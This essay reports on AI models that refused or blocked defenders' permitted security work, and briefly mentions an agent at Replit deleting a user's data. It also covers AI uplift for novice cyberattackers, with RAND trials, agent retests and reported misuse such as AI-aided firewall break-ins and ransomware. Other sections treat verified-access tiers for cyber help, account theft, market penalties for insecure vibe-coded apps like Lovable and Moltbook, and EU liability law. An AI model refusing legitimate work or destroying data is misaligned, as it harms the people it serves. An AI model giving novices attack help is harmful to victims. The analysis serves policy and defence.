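The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, commissioned the research organisation RAND to run such a trial. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 157 participants of different skill levels, tested between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had access to AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The participants attempted three attack chains, each a complete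 break-in made up of linked tasks.

AI mostly made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed a chain, at any skill level. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains with or without it. On the easiest chain, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants. Aguirre and colleagues describe this as limited evidence that novices gain more.

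They are right to be cautious, because a trial of this size can easily produce such a gap by chance. Suppose there were 40 novices in each half, and 20% finished the chain without AI and 38% with it. The 95% confidence interval for the 18-point gain would run from about −1 to 37 points. The difference between the novices' gain and the technical participants' gain would be even less certain.

Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue. If the same happens outside the laboratory, AI could increase M by retaining people who would otherwise give up in the first hour. The researchers therefore recommend that AI companies focus on not enabling new would-be attackers.

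Among people who finished a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as novices without it, and technical participants with AI were 1.4 times as fast as those without it. These differences were not statistically significant, and they are hard to interpret because AI may have changed who finished as well as how quickly they worked.

The models' safeguards slowed people down. The models refused at least one request from half of the participants with AI, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial does not show how many of them would have finished a chain without refusals.

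Other evidence on who gains most is mixed. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues compared novices who had code written by mid-2025 models with novices who had only the internet. Across 101 attempts by 38 people, those with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). A task-by-task analysis also found an advantage for those with the code, but it was not statistically significant. Among people who worked under both conditions, the weaker performers closed an average of 47% of the gap to the best. Some of that could be luck, since people who do unusually badly on one task tend to do better on the next.

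A large hacking competition suggested the opposite. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), the company Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not. Experienced teams became much more productive with agents, while less-skilled teams had weaker results. The comparison was not randomized, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Hack The Box also sells security training, so it has an interest in showing that skill still matters.

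### The same challenges with an agent

In June 2026, within a month of the first report, RAND published *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave the same challenges to the coding agent Claude Code, running on Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. Participants in the earlier study had eight hours. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and they intervened only a little, when a process got stuck.

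The models were newer, and an agent also does more of the work than a chatbot. A novice with a chatbot has to carry out its advice, notice when a step has failed, and describe the failure well enough to get a useful answer. An agent handles failed steps itself and can keep retrying. For example, if each attempt at a step succeeds 80% of the time, a person who tries each step once finishes a ten-step chain about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). With up to three independent tries at each step, the figure is 92%. The retest changed both the model and how people worked with it, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

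The consultancy Booz Allen, which sells cybersecurity services, also reports that software connecting a model to tools and memory can greatly increase what the model can do. In its August 2026 tests of 18 American and Chinese models, only one could carry out a full attack, although many others could manage parts of one. The targets were probably harder than RAND's, since the older Claude models had solved all of RAND's challenges in the spring.

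Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. This is a reasonable inference, but they did not test it on novices. The researchers ran the agent themselves, and even without using security knowledge, they may have been better than a beginner at recognising a stuck process. In one case, a model's task was also easier because a different model had left progress behind on the target.

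If the inference is right, novices have largely caught up with experts on these particular challenges, because both can get close to 100%. The challenges would then no longer be useful for measuring skill.

The targets were vulnerable systems that nobody was defending. A bank's security staff might notice an intruder and cut off access, which would force the attacker to adapt or give up. Sperisen and colleagues therefore call for tests with active defenders and point out that AI may be helping defenders too. But nobody is watching the yoga teacher's booking site, so an undefended target is realistic for a small site like hers with an unrepaired flaw. The chance that an attacker exploits a remaining flaw (e in the formula for expected harm) is therefore likely to rise more for her site than for the bank's.

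### Low-skilled attackers outside the laboratory

Real cases support that prediction. In February 2026, Amazon described a Russian-speaking attacker with limited technical skill who used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 poorly protected firewalls in over 55 countries. When a network was well defended, the attacker tended to move on to an easier one. AI seems to have increased k, the number of attacks, far more than the attacker's ability to overcome good defences.

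An unskilled person can also supply other criminals with malware. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that someone had used Claude to develop ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, and offered it for sale for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged that this person could not have built the main parts without AI. In both cases, investigators inferred the attacker's skill from the traces they found, which is less reliable than testing it.

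An attacker's skill is also becoming harder to infer from what they attempt. Anthropic analyzed real misuse of its models and found that the most sophisticated attackers are no longer the only ones who can work across every stage of an attack. The techniques people asked for still distinguished the most dangerous users from the rest, but Anthropic expects this signal to weaken as agents make advanced techniques more common.

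### What verified users can unlock

A company that blocks dangerous requests also blocks defenders, because attackers and defenders both need to know whether a flaw is exploitable. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates from leading models. OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 to reduce refusals for people who verified their identity. The programme's tiers are now called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Anthropic's equivalent is the Cyber Verification Program, which it divided into three tiers in October.

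In early December 2026, the tiers were as follows:

| Tier | Who can apply | Main checks | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals aged 18 or over, and organisations | Identity or business verification; physical security keys for individuals | Fewer refusals of defensive work on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier models |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate eligibility review; centrally managed sign-in | Fewer refusals on the newest general models, plus GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber needs further approval |
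| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations with paid plans | Identity or business verification; a second proof of identity at login | Incident response, malware analysis and confirming suspected flaws |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Evidence of professional testing; background checks; company-controlled devices | Authorised break-in tests and the development of attack code |
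| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Detailed review in collaboration with the US government | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |

The yoga teacher does not need any of these tiers to check her own site. Anthropic says its ordinary models can still review code, find vulnerabilities in the user's own source code and repair known problems. But Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) also says that the safeguards on those models block most cyber work and sometimes block secure coding by mistake.

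The difference between access tiers can be very large. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced, risky requests. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for users with Blue access, while GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95.0% for users with Red access. OpenAI designed the test around requests that its general model tends to refuse, so 2.0% is a poor measure of how much Blue helps with everyday defence. But the test suggests that verifying individuals' identity at OpenAI gives them very little extra offensive help.

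Approved users still face restrictions. OpenAI keeps the reduced refusals off until an approved user turns them on, and allows tests only on systems the user owns or has explicit permission to examine. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* prohibits extortion and mass destruction of data in every tier, along with any request that states a malicious purpose.

### Skill, identity and intent

These programmes combine checks on a person's skill, identity and intended use of the help. Skill and identity do not establish intent, since an experienced criminal can have both skill and a genuine passport, and a harmless student may have only the passport.

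Identity decides most individual applications. *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (van de Meer, September 2026) describes how Claude Code stopped van de Meer, a system administrator, partway through a session and passed his work to a weaker model because a classifier had labelled his request as cyber-related. He applied for verification and completed the process the same day. An independent researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) had a similar experience in May. Anthropic learned who they were through verification, but their skills and plans stayed the same.

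An identity check gives people more to lose, though it cannot show that they are honest. It also makes a ban harder to evade. Reporters whom curl banned could return with a new account the next day, but a criminal who has shown a passport would need a false or borrowed identity to come back.

Skill matters more in Anthropic's Red Team tier, where an in-house team can offer professional certifications, public research or a test report with the confidential parts removed. This evidence mainly shows that the applicant does the work they describe. It also directs access towards people who gain less basic ability from the tool, which fits RAND's concern about new attackers. But skill is a poor sign of good intent, and a small improvement for experts can do a great deal of harm, as in the invented example above.

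Intent is the most relevant of the three and the hardest to check. Whether a test is a service or a crime depends on whether the computer's owner has agreed to it. Anthropic therefore requires in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the system approves each test in advance. It also requires most participants to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse after approval. Red teams can still lie when they confirm this, and the retained data may include confidential details of a client's weaknesses.

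Identity checks are therefore a sensible minimum for moderately risky help. For help with building attacks, evidence of authorisation should count for more than evidence of skill. Both kinds of help still need monitoring, because an honest applicant can later turn to crime or lose control of their account.

### Students and independent researchers

OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that access should depend on objective criteria, such as identity verification, rather than on central decisions about who may defend themselves. This is a good principle, but OpenAI has not fully followed it. In August, the company described both access tiers as open to approved individuals and organisations, but individuals can no longer apply for Red access. OpenAI also considers an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security community, which is hard to judge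 objectively.

An independent researcher with only Blue access still gets standard safeguards on GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic gives individuals its newest Claude models at the Defense Access level, but does not let them apply for help building attack code. Defense Access does cover confirming that a flaw is real, so it may meet most needs of bug hunters whose reports require proof.

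Small firms can also have difficulty qualifying for Red Team Access. A security firm can show a recognised accreditation or a recent credit in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. A firm with neither needs at least two testers with professional certifications, so a one-person consultancy without such proof would not qualify. Anthropic also considers the laws of the country where an organisation operates and the risk that someone could force the organisation to hand over access. This can exclude honest defenders because of where they work, though it may be a sensible precaution.

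Students have the least evidence to support an application for verified access. They may have no employer and no completed security work, and a 17-year-old cannot apply to OpenAI. RAND's researchers worried about "onboarding", a mixture of basic skills and motivation to keep going, but a good introductory security course provides the same thing. Universities can apply to Anthropic as organisations. A better arrangement for students might be a separate tier that works only on practice computers supplied by the course, since the exercise would include permission to test them.

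Whether the exclusions are worthwhile depends on how many attackers the checks stop. Suppose 10,000 people want access, of whom 100 are criminals who would each cause $100,000 of damage with it. Checks keep out 80 of the criminals and 1,500 of the honest people. Let *b* be the average benefit of access to an honest person and to those she protects. Checking people is better than giving access to everyone when the damage prevented exceeds the benefit lost:

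80 × $100,000 > 1,500*b*, or *b* < $5,333

It is better than giving access to nobody when the remaining 8,400 honest people gain more than the remaining 20 criminals destroy:

8,400*b* > 20 × $100,000, or *b* > $238

The range between these thresholds is wide, which suggests that a check can be useful without being very accurate. But *b* is very different for a student who needs basic help and a bank's testing team, and dangerous help also raises the damage per criminal. This is a good argument for several tiers of access instead of a single yes or no.

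### Stolen and borrowed accounts

An attacker can skip the identity check by stealing an account that has already been verified. Verification makes an account a more attractive target, and the attacker's activity would appear under the owner's name.

Both companies have therefore tightened account security. Since September 2026, OpenAI has required individuals in Daybreak to use physical security keys. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, organisations that use GPT-6 Cyber through its programming interface (API) must also, by default, restrict access to approved internet addresses. Anthropic requires organisations to replace their API keys, the passwords that programs use, at least every seven days. A key stolen at a random moment would then work for three and a half days on average, compared with months or years for a key that is never replaced. From 15 December, Defense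 Access will no longer allow long-lived keys.

Limiting the number of users also reduces the risk that a thief gets access. If each account had a 1% chance of theft in a year, and thefts were independent, a team of 75 would have a 53% chance of losing at least one account (1 − 0.99⁷⁵), and a team of 25 would have a 22% chance. Defense Access has no default user limit, and on Anthropic's Team plan it applies to every user in the organisation, including those who never do security work. This is convenient for a small company, but it gives thieves more accounts to target.

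Strong logins do not stop an approved employee from helping a friend or selling access. Anthropic requires background checks for Red Team Access, but relies partly on organisations to confirm that they carry them out.

### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who has the weights can run the model privately, so nobody can check that person's identity, keep their data or suspend their account.

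Verification therefore achieves less when an open-weight model is available, especially one nearly as capable as the restricted models. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports an estimate that the open-weight model GLM-5 is about 5.7 months behind the best closed models on hacking tasks. The page summarises someone else's study, and the lag may not hold for the next model. If it did, an open-weight model would have reached the level of RAND's April retest by about October 2026. A novice might need help to run such a model, but a chatbot could provide some of it.

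If half of the criminals could do the same damage with an open-weight model, checks would prevent only $4 million of damage. Checking people would then be better than open access only when *b* is below $2,667, instead of $5,333. The lower threshold would also fall, from $238 to $119, because denying everyone access would prevent less damage too. Good open-weight models therefore strengthen the case for giving access to honest people who cannot easily pass the checks.

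Downloadable models do not make verification pointless, because the most capable closed models can still find flaws that downloadable ones miss. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, which announced the model of that name in November, describes it as a major advance in finding and fixing vulnerabilities. A lead of about six months would give verified defenders time to find and repair flaws before unskilled attackers get comparable help. Banks and large software projects can use that time if they have enough staff. The yoga teacher benefits only if her app builder uses the time to check and repair her site.

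## Whether the market punishes careless builders

App builders such as Lovable have a reason to check and repair their customers' sites if they expect unsafe sites to cost them more than the checks and repairs. The same is true of anyone else who builds software with AI, including the yoga teacher, a freelancer or a bank. If markets reliably made carelessness expensive, there would be less need to judge users' skill or require them to take precautions.

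The case for relying on markets is reasonable. When a shop's website leaks addresses, customers can move to a competitor. The freelancer who built the site loses the client and gets bad reviews, so the next job goes to someone more careful. Builders who stay in business learn from their own mistakes and other people's. The penalty also scales with the stakes without a regulator setting it, because a leak at a bank would probably drive away more business than a leak at a chess club. Companies also respond to public embarrassment, as Replit did after its agent deleted Jason Lemkin's data.

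This argument depends on five conditions:

- Someone discovers the flaw.
- People can trace it to the builder.
- The builder bears enough of the loss.
- Buyers can tell safe products from unsafe ones.
- The penalty comes soon enough to teach the builder something.

Buyers usually can't judge security before they pay, so most of the market pressure on careless builders has to come from breaches. If buyers could judge it, careless builders would lose sales even without a breach, and the other conditions would matter much less.

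### Discovering a flaw and tracing it

Many flaws are never discovered. Most of the live applications that Deng and colleagues examined had vulnerabilities, and many of the owners probably didn't know.

Well-known products get more scrutiny. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, at least two researchers independently found an exposed database at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, soon after it became popular in early 2026. A booking site used by forty students is unlikely to attract security researchers, though an attacker's automated scan may still reach it.

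Tracing a leak to its source is harder still. Suppose a thief takes the students' email addresses from the teacher's site and sends them convincing fake invoices. The students have each given the same address to dozens of other businesses, so they can't tell which one leaked it and have no reason to leave the class. Even if they suspect the booking site, several parties could be at fault, because the teacher wrote the request, the app builder's agent wrote the code, and another company may host the database.

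### When skipping a review pays

As an invented example, suppose a freelancer can save $4,000 by skipping a security review of a client's site. Without the review, there is a 5% chance of a breach that would cost everyone affected a total of $500,000, so the expected loss is $25,000. The review is clearly worth its price for the group as a whole. But if the freelancer bears only 10% of the loss, their expected share is $2,500, which is less than the $4,000 they save by skipping the review.

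Economists call the other 90% an externality, a cost that falls on people other than those whose choice caused it. The freelancer would have to bear at least 16% of the loss ($4,000 ÷ $25,000) before the review paid for itself. That figure assumes that the review prevents every breach, costs nothing in lost time, and that the freelancer knows the true risk. Changing one assumption at a time raises it considerably:

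| Assumption | Share of the loss at which a review starts to pay |
|---|---|
| Original example | 16% |
| The review prevents only half of breaches | 32% |
| The review also delays the launch, which costs $6,000 in sales | 40% |
| The freelancer believes the chance of a breach is only 1% | 80% |

The last row matters most for novices. Someone who has never heard of access control may believe the risk is zero, so no penalty, however large, would change her decision.

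People seem to take more care when they bear the loss. Ross Anderson's 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard* compares how banks in different countries handled disputed cash-machine withdrawals. American banks had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong. American banks suffered much less fraud, even though they spent less on security. Other differences between the countries may have contributed, but the comparison suggests that a bank spends its security budget more effectively when fraud costs it money.

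Anderson also cites the economist Hal Varian, who observed that people might pay $100 for software to protect their own computer but probably wouldn't pay even $1 to stop others from using that computer to attack Amazon. The teacher is in a similar position with her students' data, although she has more reason to care about people she meets every week.

### A market for lemons

In 1970, the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to explain how bad products can drive out good ones. In Anderson's version, a market has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, or "lemons", worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which are which. A buyer who thinks the chances are even will offer $2,000. At that price, nobody with a good car will sell, so only lemons remain. Once buyers realise this, the price falls to $1,000.

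Anderson applied this model to security products, and *The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) extended it to software in general. One freelancer might offer a booking site with a security review for $10,000, while another offers the same kind of site without the review for $6,000. Their demonstrations can look identical, so a client who can't verify the difference has little reason to pay the extra $4,000.

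*The Market for Silver Bullets*, an essay on the economics of security, rejects the comparison with lemons because the sellers of security lack information too. Anderson and Moore accept that software vendors often do not know how secure their products are, and someone who has never read the code is even less likely to know. This changes the model's prediction, because car owners who knew no more than the buyers would accept $2,000, and the good cars would stay on the market. But a careful builder would still earn no more than a careless one. Asking sellers to disclose what they know would also achieve little, so someone would have to test the product.

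Certification could provide that test. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), a user study of how people choose between AI systems of different quality, suggests that even a simple badge can reduce harmful choices, provided it reliably identifies the bad systems. The study concerned accuracy rather than security. Badges are also hard to make reliable when the seller pays the tester. Anderson describes how vendors paid for European security evaluations, which encouraged them to shop around for the most lenient evaluator.

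Some buyers also reward speed more than security. Anderson describes this attitude as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", and argues that it is rational in markets where a product becomes more valuable as more people use it. A social network that launches first may win users whom a safer competitor can never attract. Anderson and Moore add that companies building a platform often neglect security early on, because security makes it harder for others to develop products for the platform. An app builder could be tempted to do the same, since strict access rules can make a customer's first attempt fail. The yoga teacher gains little by launching a week early, so her main problem is probably lack of knowledge.

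### How customers and investors respond to breaches

In a survey by the security company Cyberint, over 60% of consumers said they would probably avoid a retailer that had recently suffered a breach (Security Magazine, *More than 60% of consumers would avoid a retailer post-breach*, 2024).

In practice, customers usually react more mildly. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) found no evidence that a large breach at an American retailer reduced its revenue. *Transient Customer Response to Data Breaches of Their Information* reports that digital payments on a food delivery platform fell by 9% relative to cash payments after a breach, but the gap disappeared within three months. The numbers of customers joining and leaving changed only slightly and briefly, so some people may have kept ordering but paid in cash. Breaches at a bank and an online grocer had even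 smaller effects.

*The effect of a data breach announcement on customer behavior* (Janakiraman, Lim and Rishika, 2018) found a clearer response at a retailer with several sales channels. Customers whose information had leaked showed a significant drop in spending compared with customers whose information had not. Customers also moved from the breached channel to the retailer's other channels, which probably let it keep some of their business.

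The strongest evidence of lasting punishment comes from healthcare. Public Citizen's *Study finds consumer medical data breaches can cause consumers to switch providers* describes research that used location data from a quarter of Seattle's population to study a breach at University of Washington Medicine. The research found that 77% of consumers reduced their visits by 18%, an effect that lasted more than ten months, and that 9% switched to another provider. It also linked the breach to more gym visits, which suggests that something else may also have changed in these people's lives.

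Share prices give a broader measure, because they reflect what investors expect a breach to cost a company in lost customers, repairs and other expenses. Researchers compare a share's actual return with the return expected from the wider market's movements.

Dewan and Ali's *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News* (2025) covers 776 reports of attacks on listed American companies between 2012 and 2022. Shares fell by an average of 0.15% on the day of the news and 0.30% over three days, but the fall over eleven days was not statistically significant. Dewan and Ali put the first-day loss at $309 million per company by multiplying 0.15% by the average company's market value of $206 billion. This probably overstates the average loss in dollars, because the largest companies seem to lose the smallest percentages. After widely reported attacks, the smaller half of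 the companies lost 0.79% over three days, while the larger half lost 0.06%, a fall that could easily be due to chance.

Investors also don't seem to punish carelessness in particular. Companies lost 0.79% over three days when the attack was a new kind of event for them, compared with 0.14% when it was a repeat. Companies with strong data-privacy policies lost about 1.5 percentage points more than the rest. Dewan and Ali suggest that investors react more when a breach surprises them. A company with a poor reputation may already have had a lower share price, so the small fall after a repeat attack doesn't mean its carelessness cost it nothing.

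In *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues found that share prices fell by an average of 0.89%, but the fall was not statistically significant after they allowed for unusual volatility around incidents and for similar companies' shares moving together. The exceptions were data breaches, with an average loss of 1.3%, and incidents at healthcare companies, with an average loss of 5.2%. *Do security breaches matter* covered breaches from 2005 to 2017 and found that shares typically fell just before the news and rose just after it, often by more than they had fallen.

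Some penalties last longer. Maréchal and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Lending, Minnick and Schorno, which found that breached companies' shares were down 3.5% one year after the breach, and that banks lost deposits and other companies lost sales. Maréchal and colleagues also cite Romanosky's 2016 analysis of more than 12,000 incidents, which found an average cost of $6 million but a median of only $170,000, about the same as a typical company's yearly IT security budget. A company that expects a breach to cost that much may reasonably decide against spending much more on prevention, even if its customers would want it to.

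All of these studies concern breaches that had already been discovered, made public and traced to a known company. Even then, the penalty was usually small or brief. The studies also measure what happens to companies, and a company could keep its customers but still fire the developer responsible.

### Lovable after its 2025 flaw

Many sites built with Lovable store their data with Supabase, a company that hosts databases. A visitor's browser contacts the database directly, using a key that anyone can read. This is safe only if the database has row-level security, a set of rules for which records each visitor can read or change.

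In March 2025, Matt Palmer, who worked for Lovable's competitor Replit, found a Lovable-built site that exposed about 500 users' email addresses. He and a colleague then scanned 1,645 projects from Lovable's public showcase and found inadequate rules in 170 of them (10.3%). The exposed data included phone numbers and payment details. They checked only home pages, so the true share may have been higher.

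According to Palmer's *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (2025), Lovable confirmed it had received his report but took no effective action for two months. In April it introduced a security scanner, which checked whether a project had any access rules but not whether they worked. A month later, Palmer could still add a record to the original site and mark it as paid. He published the flaw on 29 May.

Lovable and Palmer disagreed about who was responsible. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), an entry in a Spanish catalogue of vulnerabilities, rates the flaw as critical but notes that Lovable disputes it on the grounds that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data. That would make the yoga teacher responsible for a setting she had never heard of. Palmer believed that many customers didn't know they were exposing anything.

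AI-written code was probably part of the cause, since Lovable's tool produced sites that relied on these rules without making sure they were adequate. Customers also contributed by failing to configure their databases, and a human programmer could have made the same mistake.

Any penalty from customers was small compared with Lovable's growth. *Vibe-coding startup Lovable raises $400 million at $13.3 billion valuation* (Reuters, 2026) reported in August that the company's value had doubled since December. By the company's own account, its annual recurring revenue was $500 million in June (Stan, 2026, *Lovable*) and $600 million in September (Constantin, 2026, *'Now you can have an agent navigate it'*). Lovable might have grown even faster without the flaw, but the flaw clearly did not drive away most of its customers.

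Lovable did improve its security. *We just raised $400M in Series C funding* (2026) lists automatic scans, a security certification for AI agents, and pages where businesses can show customers how they protect data. These may help buyers compare products. However, a certificate for Lovable's agent does not show that the teacher's site is safe.

A second exposure in April 2026 suggests that these improvements were incomplete. The Stack reported that a February change to Lovable's permissions had made chats on public projects visible to others again. A researcher said that someone had reported the problem on 3 March, and that 48 days later Lovable had protected new projects but not existing ones. According to Sifted, a user who read one project's chat history said it included people's names, email addresses and dates of birth. CommunityOne's *Lovable Clarifies Public Project Chat Visibility*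 reproduces statements in which Lovable first denied a data breach and blamed unclear documentation, then admitted the mistake. Lovable attributed this exposure to a change in its own systems, so it is not evidence about the code the tool writes for customers.

Business buyers may have had more influence than ordinary users. In May 2025, Lovable stopped enterprise customers from making new projects public, but it only made projects and chats private by default for everyone by December. This order is consistent with large customers being able to demand better protection, though Lovable may have had other reasons for it. But large companies don't always check a tool before their employees adopt it. Constantin reports that two-thirds of the Fortune 500 use Lovable, often because staff found it themselves.

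### Moltbook's exposure and sale

Moltbook's founder, Matt Schlicht, said he had not written a single line of its code. On 31 January 2026, Wiz, a company that sells security products, told him that anyone could read and change the site's entire database. The database held 1.5 million keys for controlling agents' accounts, about 35,000 email addresses and thousands of private messages. Some messages contained keys to OpenAI accounts, which a thief could have used at the owners' expense.

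AI-written code is more clearly to blame here than in Lovable's second exposure, because AI wrote Schlicht's whole site and nobody had turned on row-level security. Schlicht could have prevented the exposure by changing that one setting, if he had known to check it. Fortune quotes Gal Nagli of Wiz as saying Wiz had found the same problem in many other vibe-coded applications.

With help from Wiz, Moltbook closed the holes in four rounds of fixes, finishing a little over three hours after Wiz first made contact. Claw Times reported that Meta acquired Moltbook on 10 March, less than six weeks later. The exposure may have lowered the price, but it did not prevent the sale. Wiz's report also revealed that only about 17,000 people owned the site's 1.5 million agents, which may have been more damaging than the exposure.

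Lovable and Moltbook attracted attention because they were successful. A small, carelessly built app that lost its users after a leak would probably not make the news, so these cases cannot show how often carelessness ruins a project.

### Whether builders learn in time

Suppose the freelancer in the earlier example skips the review on five similar projects. If the risks are independent, there is a 77% chance (0.95⁵) that none of them is breached. The freelancer would have saved $20,000 and could easily conclude that reviews are a waste of money. The same slow feedback keeps programmers from learning about security through experience.

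The two cases above give little sign that builders learn from others' mistakes. Moltbook left out row-level security eight months after Palmer had publicly described how its absence exposed data in Lovable projects. The researcher Jamieson O'Reilly said, in a news report carried by LexisNexis, that Moltbook's popularity "exploded before anyone thought to check" its database. Warnings also have to keep reaching newcomers. Lovable says that people have created more than 60 million projects since it launched in November 2024, and Stan reports Lovable as saying that 80% of its builders are non-technical.

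A toolmaker has a much better chance than its customers to learn from breaches. If 10,000 sites built with its tool each had a 5% chance of a breach, the toolmaker could expect about 500 breaches, while most of its customers would never experience one. It could then change a default for all its customers. A toolmaker under market pressure is therefore likely to learn more than a customer under the same pressure, but it has less reason to act if customers accept responsibility for their own data.

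### Hobbyists, start-ups and large firms

A hobbyist has little to lose. If someone with $2,000 in savings builds the site in the earlier example, a breach can cost her at most $2,000, however much it harms others. With a 5% chance of a breach, her expected penalty is at most $100, far below the $4,000 price of a review. She can also take the site down and start again under another name. The yoga teacher has more to lose, because her students know her and she needs them to come back. But her reputation only suffers if they find out about the leak and connect it to her site.

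A start-up can lose its whole business to a breach, but it may still have good reason to skip a thorough review. Suppose the review would take a month, and the delay would lower the start-up's chance of becoming a $10 million company from 10% to 9%. The delay would cost $100,000 on average, four times the expected loss from a breach in the earlier example, so the start-up would skip the review even if it bore all of the breach loss itself. It has more reason to do the review if its customers are hospitals or banks that refuse to buy without one, because the review then helps it grow.

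A large firm is easier to identify, can pay for the harm it causes, and may have stricter legal duties. If a breach would cost $50 million and the firm would bear 10% of that, a 5% chance of a breach gives an expected penalty of $250,000. This is a good reason to pay for a review, even if investors barely react to breaches.

However, the manager who decides whether to delay a product may not bear any of that cost. Anderson notes that managers often choose products from big-name suppliers, even when they know the products are inferior, because this makes them less likely to be fired if something goes wrong. An employer can create the same problem by rewarding developers for releasing software on time without recording who skipped a review. By the time someone discovers a flaw, the developer may have been promoted or have moved to another company.

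## Liability law and insurance

Customers and investors often punish a careless builder only mildly, but a court can make the builder compensate people harmed by a breach. In the earlier example, a $4,000 security review paid for itself only if the freelancer bore at least 16% of a $500,000 loss, but the freelancer bore 10%. Liability would have to add the other 6%, or $30,000, which would take 300 successful claimants at $100 each. Insurance can then take that cost off the builder again.

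### The EU Product Liability Directive

The EU's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2024), covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and takes effect through national laws. Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the German version applies from 9 December and covers apps, other software and AI systems. Liability is strict, so an injured person has to prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

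Software is a product under the directive whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud. It is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A vulnerability can be enough to make it defective, and a warning does not make a defective product safe.

The directive doesn't lower this standard for beginners. A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has one designed, or sells it under their own name, which includes a person who told an agent what to build. Manufacturers can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, even with the most advanced knowledge accessible. The invoice flaw is well known to specialists, so a seller who had never heard of it could not use this defence.

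AI companies are manufacturers of their own systems, but their liability for what customers build with them is less clear. If an app builder supplies a faulty login service that runs inside the finished app, an injured person can probably claim against it as the maker of a defective component. The claim is weaker if the tool only writes source code that the user takes elsewhere, because the directive treats mere source code as information. Component makers also have a defence if the defect comes from the design of the finished product or from instructions they received. A toolmaker might therefore blame the user's prompt. That argument would be weak if the prompt never mentioned access control, but courts have not yet decided such cases.

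When several parties are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. An attacker's involvement does not reduce the parties' liability, and terms of service cannot limit it. Lovable's argument that customers accept responsibility for their data would therefore not defeat a victim's claim under the directive, though it could affect how Lovable and its customer divide the cost.

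The directive's main weakness is that it covers only death or personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Financial loss or loss of privacy, such as from a leak, does not trigger liability by itself. Jason Lemkin could not have claimed under the directive for his deleted database, because its records were used for professional purposes.

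The directive makes claims for harms on the list easier to prove. Courts can order a defendant to disclose evidence, and they presume a defect if the defendant does not. They can also presume a defect when the technology makes proof excessively difficult, provided the claimant shows that a defect is likely. This should help people who cannot inspect an app's code themselves.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

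The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, aims to prevent breaches rather than compensate for them. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers of connected products will have to assess security risks, test their products regularly and handle vulnerabilities for a support period, which is normally at least five years according to the law firm Orrick's guide, *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). National authorities will be able to fine manufacturers up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for the most serious failures.

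Reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The first two deadlines also apply to severe security incidents. Because the duty to report begins only when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem, it may never apply to a novice who doesn't look for attacks.

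The Act also leaves out much of the software that beginners build. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the Commission's non-binding guidance of July 2026, the Act covers apps downloaded to a phone but generally not web applications used only through a browser. That exempts nearly all of the vibe-coded applications that Deng and colleagues found. The Product Liability Directive does not exclude web applications in this way.

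The same distinction applies to AI tools. The Act would normally cover a coding agent that a developer installs, but not an app builder that works only in a browser. Even for an installed agent, the Act seems to regulate the agent's own security and to leave responsibility for the finished program with the person who sells it. Someone who builds a product from bought components and sells it under their own name is the manufacturer of the whole product.

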